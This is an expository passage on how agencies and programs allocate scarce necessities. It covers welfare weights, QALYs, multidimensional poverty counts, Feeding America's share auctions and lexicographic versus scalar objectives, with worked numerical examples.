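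Weights can also correct for income twice. OMB notes that agencies value preventing a death at the same amount whatever the person's income, typically $10 million to $12 million in 2022. If an analyst multiplied $11 million by the weights, preventing a death would be worth $29 million for someone on half the median income and about $4 million for someone on twice the median. Viscusi's (2024) objections to the weights in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function* include unequal protection from the risk of death and the assumption that everyone has the same utility function. Analysts can avoid the first problem by not weighting a value that already ignores income, but the assumption about utility is much harder to avoid.

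The American weights did not last long. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (31 January 2025), required OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, confirms that the 2023 revisions "are gone". In April 2025, OMB also rescinded the new version of a companion circular on federal programmes, which had used the same weights.

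### Can anyone compare two people's well-being?

In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that a dollar was worth more to one person than to another. He retold a story about a Brahmin who told an official in India that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could think of no evidence that would prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but he objected to economists presenting this assumption as a scientific finding.

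Many economists then tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. The "new welfare economics" endorsed a change only if it made someone better off and nobody worse off. This rules out most decisions about a scarce necessity, because giving one household more leaves less for others. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes two assessments of this approach. Clifford Hildreth reported in 1953 that critics thought it answered too narrow a range of questions, and John Chipman and James Moore judged it a failure in 1978.

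In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Adding up unweighted bids is one way to apply this test. Manski cites a review of criminal justice policy which acknowledges that such calculations can favour moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one, where residents can pay more for safety. The review still defends the method because compensation is possible in principle. But a planner who adds up unweighted dollars to decide where the police would do more good is also making a comparison between people, one that sets η to zero and so treats a dollar as equally valuable in both neighbourhoods.

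In 1955 John Harsanyi defended comparisons of different people's happiness, which people make by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. He thought it reasonable to assume that two people would react to the same situation in the same way unless they differed in some identifiable respect, such as upbringing or health. The Brahmin would therefore have to point to something that made him more capable of happiness. Robbins could reply that this puts the burden of proof on the Brahmin without showing that he is mistaken. But who has the burden of proof matters a great deal when a program must divide the water today.

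Harsanyi also asked what a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the poor man or the rich woman would send the next litre to the man, because it would raise their expected utility by about 0.01 instead of 0.0003. In general, such a person would maximise average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but concluded that people would protect the worst-off, so this kind of reasoning doesn't settle how to combine people's well-being.

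Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows how little a planner can do with rankings alone. Suppose three households are choosing between three ways to divide the tanker's water.

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 500 litres | 300 litres | 200 litres |
| Plan 2 | 200 litres | 500 litres | 300 litres |
| Plan 3 | 300 litres | 200 litres | 500 litres |

If each household wants as much water as possible, two of the three prefer plan 2 to plan 1, two prefer plan 1 to plan 3, and two prefer plan 3 to plan 2. Majority voting therefore cannot rank the plans. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, any rule that produces a consistent ranking from every possible set of individual rankings must let one person dictate the result, sometimes go against a unanimous preference, or let the choice between two options depend on how people rank a third.

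Amartya Sen pointed out that the theorem depends on the planner knowing only how each person ranks the options. If she also knows that household A has a sick baby and would gain far more from the extra water, she can choose plan 1. To maximise total well-being, she has to compare the size of people's gains, but to help the worst-off she only has to know who is worst off, and needs no value for η.

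Sen also showed that rough comparisons can be enough. If a planner is sure only that the rich woman feels things at most ten times as intensely as the poor man, the next litre should still go to him, because his gain in the model is 37 times hers. Robbins's objection therefore matters most in close cases.

In *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how much a dollar is worth to different people needs strong assumptions, and that somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. He suggests that older people should probably have lower weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left to live. Designers who set weights by income alone have still decided that age should make no difference.

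Manski does not recommend a particular welfare function. He thinks economists should write down the one they use so that others can see what policies follow from it. But he worries that they sometimes pick one that justifies a policy they already favour. Publishing the results for several values of η would make such a choice harder to hide. Manski also criticises the usual assumption that people care only about what happens to themselves. A household may have views about how much water its neighbours should get, or about whether an agency may favour some people over others. A formula with a single value of η leaves these views out.

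### Should the tax system do the work instead?

Capra and Kniesner argue that governments should redistribute income through taxes and transfers rather than regulations. The argument is strong when cash is available. Suppose a water-filter scheme costs households on the median income $2 for each dollar of benefit to households on half the median. With η = 1.4, each dollar of benefit counts as $2.64, so the scheme passes. But if the government instead collected the $2 in tax, it might deliver $1.33 to the poorer households after allowing for administration and for people working less. Those households would prefer $1.33 in cash to a filter worth $1 to them.

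A weight above one can still be justified. In the example, it costs $1.50 in tax to deliver a dollar in cash. If the filter scheme cost only $1.30 for each dollar of benefit, it would be a cheaper way to help the same people, yet an analyst who used no weights would reject it. The cost of transfers limits the weight to about 1.5, but only when the government is able and willing to make them.

Weights based on income can also discourage people from earning more. If the poor man's pay doubled from $3 to $6, his weight would halve, and he might get less water. That loss works like a tax on his raise, on top of any income tax. The effect hardly matters for a single emergency delivery, but it could for a permanent housing or food programme.

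Atkinson and Stiglitz's argument for relying on the income tax does not cover the man who buys insulin, because his needs differ from those of other people with the same income. The tanker's program also cannot change anyone's taxes.

### Weights that change in a crisis

In the income formula, two people's relative weights depend only on the ratio between their incomes. With η = 1, the poor man's weight would still be 100 times the rich woman's if everyone's income fell by half. Many hospitals, by contrast, change their priorities in an emergency, from treating the sickest patients first to saving as many lives as possible. For instance, New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a flu pandemic made saving the most lives the main goal.

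*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this switch by letting the weights depend on society's overall welfare. It weights people's well-being directly, using measures such as the chance of survival, and assumes that well-being is comparable between people.

Weighting people's dollars is difficult because the weights affect the level of welfare, which in turn determines the weights. Suppose one patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival and another has 50 per cent. A hospital's only ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it.

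| | Weaker patient's chance | Stronger patient's chance | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator to the stronger patient | 10% | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| Ventilator to the weaker patient | 20% | 50% | 35% | 20% |

Suppose the hospital defines a crisis as welfare below 40 per cent. In a crisis it maximises the average chance, and otherwise it maximises the lowest. If it assumes a crisis, it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient. Welfare, measured by the average, is then 55 per cent, which is too high for a crisis. If it assumes that times are normal, it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient. Welfare, measured by the lowest chance, is then 20 per cent, which is a crisis. A program that updated its rule after each calculation would switch between the two patients forever.

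Echenique and colleagues therefore impose a consistency condition. The level of welfare that determines the weights must equal the level that those weights produce. In their simplest version, with chances written as fractions,

**welfare = (1 − welfare) × average chance + welfare × lowest chance**

When welfare is low, the average counts for more, and when it is high, the lowest chance does. Solving the equation gives

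**welfare = average chance ÷ (1 + average chance − lowest chance)**

Giving the ventilator to the stronger patient yields 0.55 ÷ 1.45, or about 0.38. Giving it to the weaker one yields 0.35 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.30. The stronger patient gets it, and the contradiction disappears because the weights change gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

With more ventilators, treating the weaker patients first can give higher welfare. Suppose a hospital has 60 ventilators for 100 patients, with the same chances of survival as before. If ten patients are weak, welfare is 0.47 when they are treated first and 0.46 when the strong are. If 30 are weak, the figures are 0.41 and 0.43. The better order switches at 20 weak patients, or at 15 if the hospital has only 20 ventilators.

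The formula gives too much weight to the single worst-off patient. If 29 ventilators are available for 30 weak patients, treating 29 of them still leaves one with a 10 per cent chance, so the lowest chance does not improve. The formula then gives the weak patients no priority, even though the hospital could help nearly all of them.

Echenique and colleagues derive the triage rule from the assumption that a society that prefers some unequal outcome to an equal one should still prefer it when everyone's well-being shrinks in the same proportion. They also study the opposite assumption, which gives the worst-off more priority as conditions worsen. Indonesia's government did this during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 by giving scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts.

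The right assumption for a necessity may depend on whether people need a minimum amount of it to survive. If 100 people each need 15 litres of water to survive the day and the tanker holds 1,000, everyone would die if they each got an equal share of 10 litres, but giving 15 litres each to 66 people could save those 66. A family that loses a tenth of its income in a recession faces no such threshold, and the same money usually does more good in a poor household than in a comfortable one.

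## Which measures other than money have been used, and what do they leave out?

Weights adjust the amount of money a household bids, so a household with nothing to bid still scores zero. Many organisations that share out necessities start from other measures. Health services count years of healthy life, the United Nations counts deprivations, relief agencies count litres of water and calories, and one American charity invented its own currency.

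### Years of healthy life

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, with full health weighted at one and death at zero. Suppose a patient would live for four years at a weight of 0.5 without treatment, and six years at 0.75 with it. The treatment adds 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 QALYs, whether the patient is rich or poor. If it costs £10,000, a health service pays £4,000 per QALY. It can compare that figure with the cost per QALY of a hip replacement or a vaccine.

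The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, researchers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a worse state, such as being unable to walk. An answer of seven years gives a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, they ask people to imagine a treatment that either cures them or kills them at once. Someone who would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of death also gives the state a weight of 0.7. The two methods often produce different weights for the same state, partly because answers to the gamble also depend on how people feel about risk.

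The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which Kremer and colleagues used for the Kenyan springs, measures health lost instead of health gained, so its weights run from zero for full health to one for death. In the 1990s, the Global Burden of Disease study asked health experts to trade off extending the lives of healthy people against extending the lives of disabled people. From its 2010 edition, it instead asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. Preventing 30 years of blindness was worth 18 DALYs under the old weight and is worth 6 under the new one. Preventing a death that would come ten years early is worth 10 under either, so a planner's ranking of the two would have reversed, although blindness itself had not changed.

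The most serious objection to these units is that they disadvantage disabled people. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and each would live another 20 years if treated. One is otherwise healthy, so saving her adds 20 QALYs. The other cannot walk, so his years are weighted at 0.7 and saving him adds 14. A program that maximises QALYs and has one hospital bed would give it to her. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because a disability that is already a misfortune also lowers a person's priority for treatment. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment under Medicaid, partly because it thought the survey answers behind the ranking undervalued disabled people's lives.

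Peter Singer and colleagues replied to Harris in 1995 with a version of Harsanyi's argument, in which people who don't know which patient they will be choose the rule that produces the most QALYs. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks both patients have an equal claim to go on living.

Another reply is that the weights are wrong. People with disabilities often rate their own lives more highly than the public imagines. If the man's own answers gave a weight of 0.9, saving him would add 18 QALYs. But a treatment that let him walk for those 20 years would add only 2 QALYs, instead of 6. At a weight of one, the program would treat the two patients equally, but curing paralysis would add no QALYs.

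Some analysts avoid counting a disability against a patient by treating every added year of life as equal, while still giving credit for better health in the years the patient would have lived anyway. A disabled patient and a non-disabled patient who would gain the same number of years then score the same. But so do a drug that adds five years of severe pain and one that adds five comfortable years. It seems better to accept this in decisions about whom to rescue than to let a disability count against someone, but a health service choosing between the two drugs would need the ordinary quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

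Health units also leave out everything except health. A dry room or a hot meal adds QALYs only by preventing illness, so a program that allocated housing by QALYs would give no weight to privacy or to living near work.

### What people can do with their goods

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a broader measure in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?* He argued that a planner should look at what goods enable people to do. He later used the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life. A person's "capability" is the set of functionings actually open to them.

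People turn the same goods into functionings at different rates. Suppose two women each receive 30 litres of water a day at a standpipe. One carries all of it home, but the other has arthritis and can carry only ten litres. Tripling her ration would not help, because she could still carry only ten litres, so she needs the water delivered. Comparing the women's incomes would not reveal this difference, just as it did not reveal the difference between the two men when one had to buy insulin.

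Asking people how satisfied they are can also miss unmet need. Sen warns that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little. The same problem complicates the use of disabled people's own ratings in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A high rating may reflect a good life or lowered expectations, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion rather than fix a list.

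The main practical objection to using capabilities as a measure is that nobody can observe them directly. In one of Sen's examples, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, although only the first could have chosen to eat. Surveys mostly record what people have and do, so a program that relied on them would confuse fasting with starving.

### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that uses survey data to count how many deprivations each household suffers at once. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the University of Oxford apply it in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

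UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) lists ten indicators, each with its own cut-off for deprivation. The two health indicators are whether anyone in the household is undernourished and whether a child has died in the past five years. The two education indicators are whether anyone has completed six years of schooling and whether every school-aged child attends school. Each of these four has a weight of one sixth. The other six cover cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets, with a weight of one eighteenth each. A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and its members count as poor if the score is at least one third.

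Suppose a village has four households of equal size. The table compares their scores under the official weights and under equal weights of one tenth for each indicator.

| Household | Deprivations | Official score | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Undernourished child, child out of school | 33% (poor) | 20% |
| B | Undernourished child, wood for cooking, shared toilet | 28% | 30% |
| C | Wood for cooking, shared toilet, no electricity, earth floor | 22% | 40% (poor) |
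| D | All the deprivations of A and C | 56% (poor) | 60% (poor) |

Half the village counts as poor under either set of weights, but whether A and C are poor depends on which set is used. The cut-off matters just as much. With the official weights, only D would count as poor at a cut-off of one half, but all four households would at one fifth.

The cut-offs for individual indicators can also decide whether a household counts as poor. UNDP considers a household deprived of drinking water if the nearest safe source is at least a 30-minute walk away, round trip. Suppose B's tap is a 25-minute round trip away. If it breaks and the next one is a 35-minute round trip away, B's score rises to one third and the household counts as poor. With a 20-minute cut-off, it would have counted as poor before the tap broke.

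The choice of cut-off greatly affects how many people are counted as poor. BusinessWorld reports that 3.9 per cent of Filipinos were poor by the 2025 index and another 5.2 per cent were "vulnerable", UNDP's label for scores between one fifth and one third. Lowering the cut-off to one fifth would more than double the number counted as poor.

The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average score among the poor (Dehingia, 2025, *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*). In the village, half the people are poor and their average score is 44 per cent, so the MPI is 0.22. If D gets electricity, the share of poor people stays the same but the MPI falls to 0.21. A government therefore gets some credit for helping people who remain poor.

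As an objective function, though, the MPI would give odd results. Suppose a program has enough food for one undernourished child. Feeding the child in D lowers the MPI from 0.22 to 0.18. Feeding the child in A lowers it to 0.14, because A drops below the cut-off and its remaining deprivation no longer counts. Feeding the child in B changes nothing, because B was never counted as poor. The program would therefore choose A over D, even though D is worse off, and would place no value on food for B.

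The index also records some harms that no delivery can undo. A household in which a child died two years ago keeps that part of its score for another three years, whatever it receives. The score is evidence of hardship, but it doesn't show what would help. It also doesn't distinguish a slightly undernourished child from a starving one, or show which member of the household is hungry.

These faults matter less when comparing countries, which is the MPI's purpose, but even then the count depends partly on the available data. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people out of 6.3 billion in 108 countries, the first increase since the index began in 2010. The increase was 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, but allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that 15.8 million of it came from revised population estimates in countries with no new survey data. Changes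 in which indicators the surveys covered also contributed. A program that sent aid wherever the count had risen would send some of it because of a statistical revision.

### Baskets and standard rations

In an emergency, relief agencies rarely have time to survey ten indicators, so they often work from physical standards. The Sphere Handbook, which many agencies follow, gives planning figures of 15 litres of water and 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. Anyone can check whether 15 litres arrived, and a household gains nothing by exaggerating how much water it needs.

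When markets still work, agencies may turn such standards into a minimum expenditure basket, a list of what a household needs each month with the local cost of each item. Suppose food for a family of five costs $90 and fuel, soap, water and rent cost $60. The basket costs $150, so a family that can earn $70 needs another $80. If food prices rise by half, the basket costs $195 and the gap grows to $125. The calculation still uses prices, but only to measure what the goods cost, not how much the family would bid for them.

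The main weakness of a standard ration is that it is set for the average person. Suppose one household has a breastfeeding mother who needs 2,500 kilocalories a day and four small children who need 1,200 each. Another has five farm labourers who need 2,740 each. Together the ten people need 21,000 kilocalories, which is what the Sphere figure provides. But each household receives 10,500, which is 3,200 more than the first needs and 3,200 less than the second needs. Agencies following the Handbook adjust the average for a population's age, activity and climate. That corrects the total for a camp, but it would not change either household's ration here, because the total is already right.

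The two households could solve this problem by trading, but a family that needs insulin could not, because the basket contains none and the neighbours have none to trade.

A basket also leaves out whatever its designers did not think to list, and an optimiser will exploit the omission. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements. At 1939 prices it cost $39.93 a year and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Stigler did not recommend that anyone eat it. His requirements did not include taste or variety, so the cheapest diet had almost none of either.

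### A currency for food banks

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, used to allocate it through a queue, as Prendergast (2017) describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received relative to a measure of local poverty called the Goal Factor. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload. If it refused, the load still counted as food it had received.

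The queue counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of chicken. On average, it gave each client the same number of pounds of food, as intended. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. In a case that became notorious among food bank directors, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

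Selling the food would have revealed which food banks wanted what, but Feeding America rejected this because those in the poorest areas might also be the worst at raising money. In 2005 it replaced the queue with auctions in which food banks bid with an artificial currency called shares. Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, was on the committee that designed the system. Several directors on the committee were suspicious of markets, and one told him that socialism was their reason for running a food bank.

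Each food bank received an initial budget of shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) gives the revised formula, which is based on how often people at different incomes use food pantries. A person below the poverty line counts for 0.73, a person between the line and 185 per cent of it for 0.22, and anyone richer for 0.05. For example, if two regions have a million people each, and the first has 100,000 people in the lowest group and 100,000 in the middle one, its weighted total is 135,000. If the second has 200,000 and 150,000, its weighted total is 211,500, so its food bank gets 57 per cent more shares.

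Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads in auctions held twice a day, and the highest bidder spends the shares it bid. At midnight Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to the Goal Factor. The committee member who had worried that Los Angeles would outbid everyone for frozen chicken was delighted to realise that the other food banks would receive the shares it spent that night.

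### What the auctions revealed

Prices varied widely between foods rather than staying at one share per pound. Prendergast found that between 2005 and 2011 a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) gives a more extreme estimate of 116 pounds of produce for one pound of pasta.

Vegetable prices were low because many food banks already had so much produce from local donors that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them, not because hungry people hardly need vegetables. The last gallon of water was worth similarly little to Jevons's well-supplied household. A planner could not have found these prices in a supermarket, because they depended on what the food banks already had in their warehouses.

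Suppose two truckloads of equal weight are auctioned, and the cereal sells for 9,800 shares and the produce for 200, which is the average ratio between their prices. At midnight the 10,000 shares go back to the food banks. A food bank with 2 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 200 shares, enough to buy the next truckload of produce. In effect, 196 of those shares came from the food bank that bought the cereal.

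Willingness to pay is still the value of a good divided by the marginal value of the currency, but the currency is now shares instead of dollars. Budgets based on need stop cash from affecting the bids, but another share is still worth less to a food bank with generous local donors. Prendergast found that these "food rich" banks saved their shares for the most popular loads and bid aggressively for them, so wealth in food still gave them an advantage. They also left the cheaper staples to food banks that had little of anything, and some never spent all their shares. Feeding America stops giving shares to a food bank that has accumulated 200,000.

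### Who gained

Prendergast (2017) divided food banks by whether they bought more or less than the average amount of expensive food. Those that bought less got 66 per cent more cheap food and 10 per cent more expensive food than they would have received from the queue. The others got less of both. The socialist director became one of the system's strongest supporters and concentrated on the cheaper loads.

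Under the queue, a food bank with a 10 per cent higher Goal Factor, Feeding America's measure of need, received 10 per cent more pounds of food. Under the auctions, it received only 4.3 per cent more, according to the 2016 draft. Food banks with a high Goal Factor were usually large and had more food from other sources, so they bought better food or left shares unspent. The smaller difference in pounds is therefore not clear evidence of worse targeting. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) reports that small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, "at little nutritional cost", and that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year.

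Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates the gain separately, using bids made between 2014 and 2017 and a model of how food banks manage their stocks. In simulations, the auctions brought the same benefit as increasing the quantity of food under the queue by 32.7 per cent, and on average 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 17.1 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Altmann attributes 36 per cent of the gain to letting food banks show how strongly they want a load, and 48 per cent to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. A charity that cannot run auctions with prices might therefore still gain a lot by letting recipients see everything available that day.

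These estimates treat a food bank's bids as evidence of what the food is worth, but the people who eat it don't bid. If directors care more about volume than nutrition, or misjudge what their clients like, the prices will reflect that. None of the estimates measures whether anyone's health improved.

The 2016 draft reports that the supply of food also rose, from about 220 million pounds a year to nearly 350 million. Around 12 million of this came from food banks selling surplus food to one another for shares, which they couldn't do under the queue. Within seven months of the change, supply was about 50 million pounds above the usual 140 million for that period. The timing suggests that the auctions helped, perhaps because Feeding America could accept donations it would previously have struggled to place. But Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the auctions began and may have prompted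 some of the donations. Prendergast acknowledges that the auctions' effect on supply is hard to prove.

### Protecting the smaller food banks

The directors on the committee worried more about details that might favour large organisations than about markets in principle. With open bidding, a large food bank could pay someone to watch the auction and outbid everyone in the last few seconds. Sealed bids prevented this, and Feeding America listed each load at least two hours in advance.

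A small food bank might not have enough shares for a truckload of cereal, so food banks with a Goal Factor below the median could borrow shares without interest. They repaid the loan with at least half of their nightly allocation. Small food banks that couldn't use a whole truckload could bid jointly and split it. About 11 per cent of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 involved credit, and between 1.2 and 2 per cent of winning bids over the longer period from 2005 were joint.

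Two other safeguards were barely used. Any food bank could ask Feeding America to bid on its behalf, but none did except when a director was on holiday. A Fairness and Equity Committee could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50 per cent, for instance after a factory closed, but it never received a request. Prendergast takes this as strong evidence that small food banks were not at a disadvantage. The figures on who received the food are better evidence, since an overworked director may not have had time to appeal. The safeguards may still have mattered, because the food banks voted on the new system and might have rejected it without them.

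### Where artificial money works less well

Feeding America showed that an organisation can use prices, and the information they carry, without using cash. Its auctions revealed that one food bank wanted pasta and another wanted rice, but Feeding America still had to judge how much each one needed. It did this through the Goal Factor, the formula that determined how much each food bank could spend, so a mistake in that formula would affect every auction.

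This is a bigger problem for individuals than for food banks. A regional food bank serves so many people that unusual needs largely average out, and poverty statistics give a fair idea of the total. To set the right budget for a single household, an agency would have to know about the insulin and the arthritis. Individuals also can't wait as easily. More than a million pounds of food passed through the auctions each day, so a food bank that lost one load could save its shares for a similar one later in the week, but a family without food today gains little from having more shares on Friday. Prendergast (2015) suggests that local food pantries could receive artificial money too, but notes that many clients travel to a pantry outside their own neighbourhood, so a budget based on the neighbourhood's poverty might miss them.

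Even food banks found the auctions too slow for some goods. Fresh produce was often close to spoiling when donors offered it, and an auction delayed collection by at least a day. By 2015 Feeding America had decided to take produce out of the auctions and give it to whichever food bank could collect it fastest. A patient who needs antivenom or a ventilator can't wait for an auction and may be unable to bid.

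An auction in artificial money, like a menu of free options, needs at least two goods. If households could spend their tokens only on the tanker's water, they should all bid all of them, and the bids would reflect only the budgets the agency chose.

Resale can make money matter again, as when people queue for water and then sell it. Suppose the poor man and the rich woman each receive 20 tokens to bid for water and other supplies, and people start trading tokens at 10 cents each. He can sell his for $2, which is two thirds of what he normally spends in a day. She can buy as many as she likes, so her bids once again depend on what a dollar is worth to her. Feeding America banned food banks from exchanging shares for dollars, but such a ban is much easier to enforce among 210 charities than among thousands of households.

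## Can unlike needs be put on one scale?

An agency may know how many litres of water, nights of shelter and years of healthy life each of its plans would provide and still not know which plan is best. A program that maximises a single objective function requires a rate of exchange between the three. Some people reject any such rate when lives are at stake, and others think that some needs are too different to compare. Decision theorists have worked out what each view implies for someone who has to choose.

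### Four axioms

The standard result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who considered a person choosing between gambles. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out their four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person considers at least one of them as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
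3. Independence: someone who prefers P to Q also prefers a coin toss between P and R to a coin toss between Q and R, whatever R is and however biased the coin.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

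Continuity makes the measurement possible. Suppose that, for one woman, surviving the night in a warm house has a utility of one and dying has a utility of zero. If she is indifferent between surviving the night in a cold house and a gamble that gives her the warm house but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, the cold house has a utility of 0.999999. Warmth is then worth a millionth as much to her as staying alive. She could place food, medicine or a dry bed on the same scale by asking what risk of death she would accept to get each one.

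### Comfort and the risk of death

Someone who thinks that no amount of comfort is worth a life may prefer the cold house to the gamble however small the risk of death, even if it is one in a billion. But if the risk is zero, she is certain to get the warm house, which she prefers to the cold one. No level of risk makes her indifferent between the gamble and the cold house, so continuity fails.

A milder version of her view satisfies all four axioms. Suppose comfort can add at most one unit of utility to a person's life, and death subtracts 10,000. No amount of comfort would then make up for certain death. But a one-in-a-million risk of death lowers expected utility by only 0.01 units, so it is worth taking for a warm night that adds 0.02. Many people who say that comfort is never worth a life may hold only this milder view.

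People's behaviour suggests that unlike needs can be put on one scale. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* describes someone who crosses a street, realises he dropped a £5 note before crossing, and goes back for it, although a car might kill him. American regulators accept similar trade-offs when they value preventing a death at about $11 million.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, doubt that such examples prove much. They accept that people take small risks of catastrophe for small gains, but question whether it would be unreasonable to refuse. Stefánsson agrees, and adds that the man with the £5 note may never have thought about the car. All three are right that people's habits don't settle what is rational. But refusing consistently would be very hard, because almost everything a person does for comfort slightly changes their chance of dying.

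Stefánsson's own argument against refusing works in small steps. Suppose a household has 19 litres of water a day and would die with none. It should be willing to exchange the 19 litres for a gamble between 20 and 18 if the odds of getting 20 are good enough. If the bad result becomes 17 litres instead of 18, a slightly better chance of 20 should make up for the difference. The same goes for 16, 15 and so on down to zero. By the end, the household accepts some risk of death for a twentieth litre. The argument relies only on the willingness to make each small trade and the transitivity of indifference, not on the independence axiom.

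To escape the conclusion, Stefánsson suggests a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic and the small trades stop. A natural threshold for water would be the subsistence level of 15 litres. The household would then accept a gamble whose bad result was 15 litres if the odds were good enough, but would refuse one whose bad result was 14 litres at any odds. It is hard to see why losing the fifteenth litre should matter so much more than losing the sixteenth, although Stefánsson allows the boundary to be fuzzy. He also thinks someone could accept a threshold and still risk catastrophe for a large enough gain, and refusing however large the gain seems to him "too extreme".

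### Why strict priority has no single number

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that people who satisfy every axiom except continuity can still maximise expected utility, but their utilities are lists of numbers. They compare two lists by the first number, then by the second if the first is tied, and so on, which is called lexicographic priority.

Shakerinava and colleagues work out a simple case in which any chance of one terrible outcome makes a gamble worse than every gamble without that risk. Two numbers are then enough to rank gambles, the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome and the expected utility if it is avoided. A program would use the expected utility only to break ties between gambles with the same probability.

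Under a lexicographic objective that ranks survival above warmth, warmth would affect the program's choice only when plans carried exactly the same risk of death, which would be rare. Suppose one heating plan carries a 1.00 per cent risk that somebody dies and leaves 10,000 people cold, while another carries a 1.01 per cent risk and keeps everyone warm. The program would have to choose the first plan. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

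The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no formula can combine safety and comfort into one score when both vary continuously and comfort matters only between equally safe plans. Suppose there were such a formula, with comfort running from zero to one. At each level of safety, the plan with full comfort would score higher than the plan with none, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of safety could not overlap, because a safer plan with no comfort must still score higher than a less safe one with full comfort. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But there are too few fractions for this, because they can be numbered one by one, which is impossible for the levels of a continuous range.

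When there are finitely many options, a large weight on safety can produce the same ranking as always putting safety before comfort. Suppose comfort scores range from 0 to 100, and any two plans with different risks differ in risk by at least 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 as a probability. If the program multiplies the probability of safety by two million and adds the comfort score, the smallest difference in safety is worth 200 points, so comfort can never outweigh it because comfort scores differ by at most 100.

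The weight works only for the list it was made for. If a new plan is safer by 0.001 percentage points, that advantage is worth 20 points, and comfort can outweigh it. The designer could choose a much larger weight, but the usual number format on a computer keeps only about 16 significant digits. With a weight of 10¹⁷, a five-point difference in comfort would usually be lost to rounding, and the program could no longer use comfort to break ties.

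I do not think this counts much against finite weights. A designer who sets one has to state how much safety is worth giving up for a given gain in comfort, and other people can then argue about it.

### One reward for a learning system

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to maximise the total. The reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They thought one reward could also represent many goals at once, for instance as a weighted combination.

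A weighted combination can't always represent a preference for sharing. For example, a program might deliver ten litres of water each day to one of two equally needy households, A or B. If it always chooses the same household, that household averages ten litres a day and the other gets none. If it tosses a fair coin each day, each household averages five litres. A worst-off-first objective therefore ranks the coin toss above always choosing A or always choosing B. But a weighted combination gives a fixed reward for each delivery to A and a fixed reward for each delivery to B, so the coin toss earns the average of the two, which can't be higher than both.

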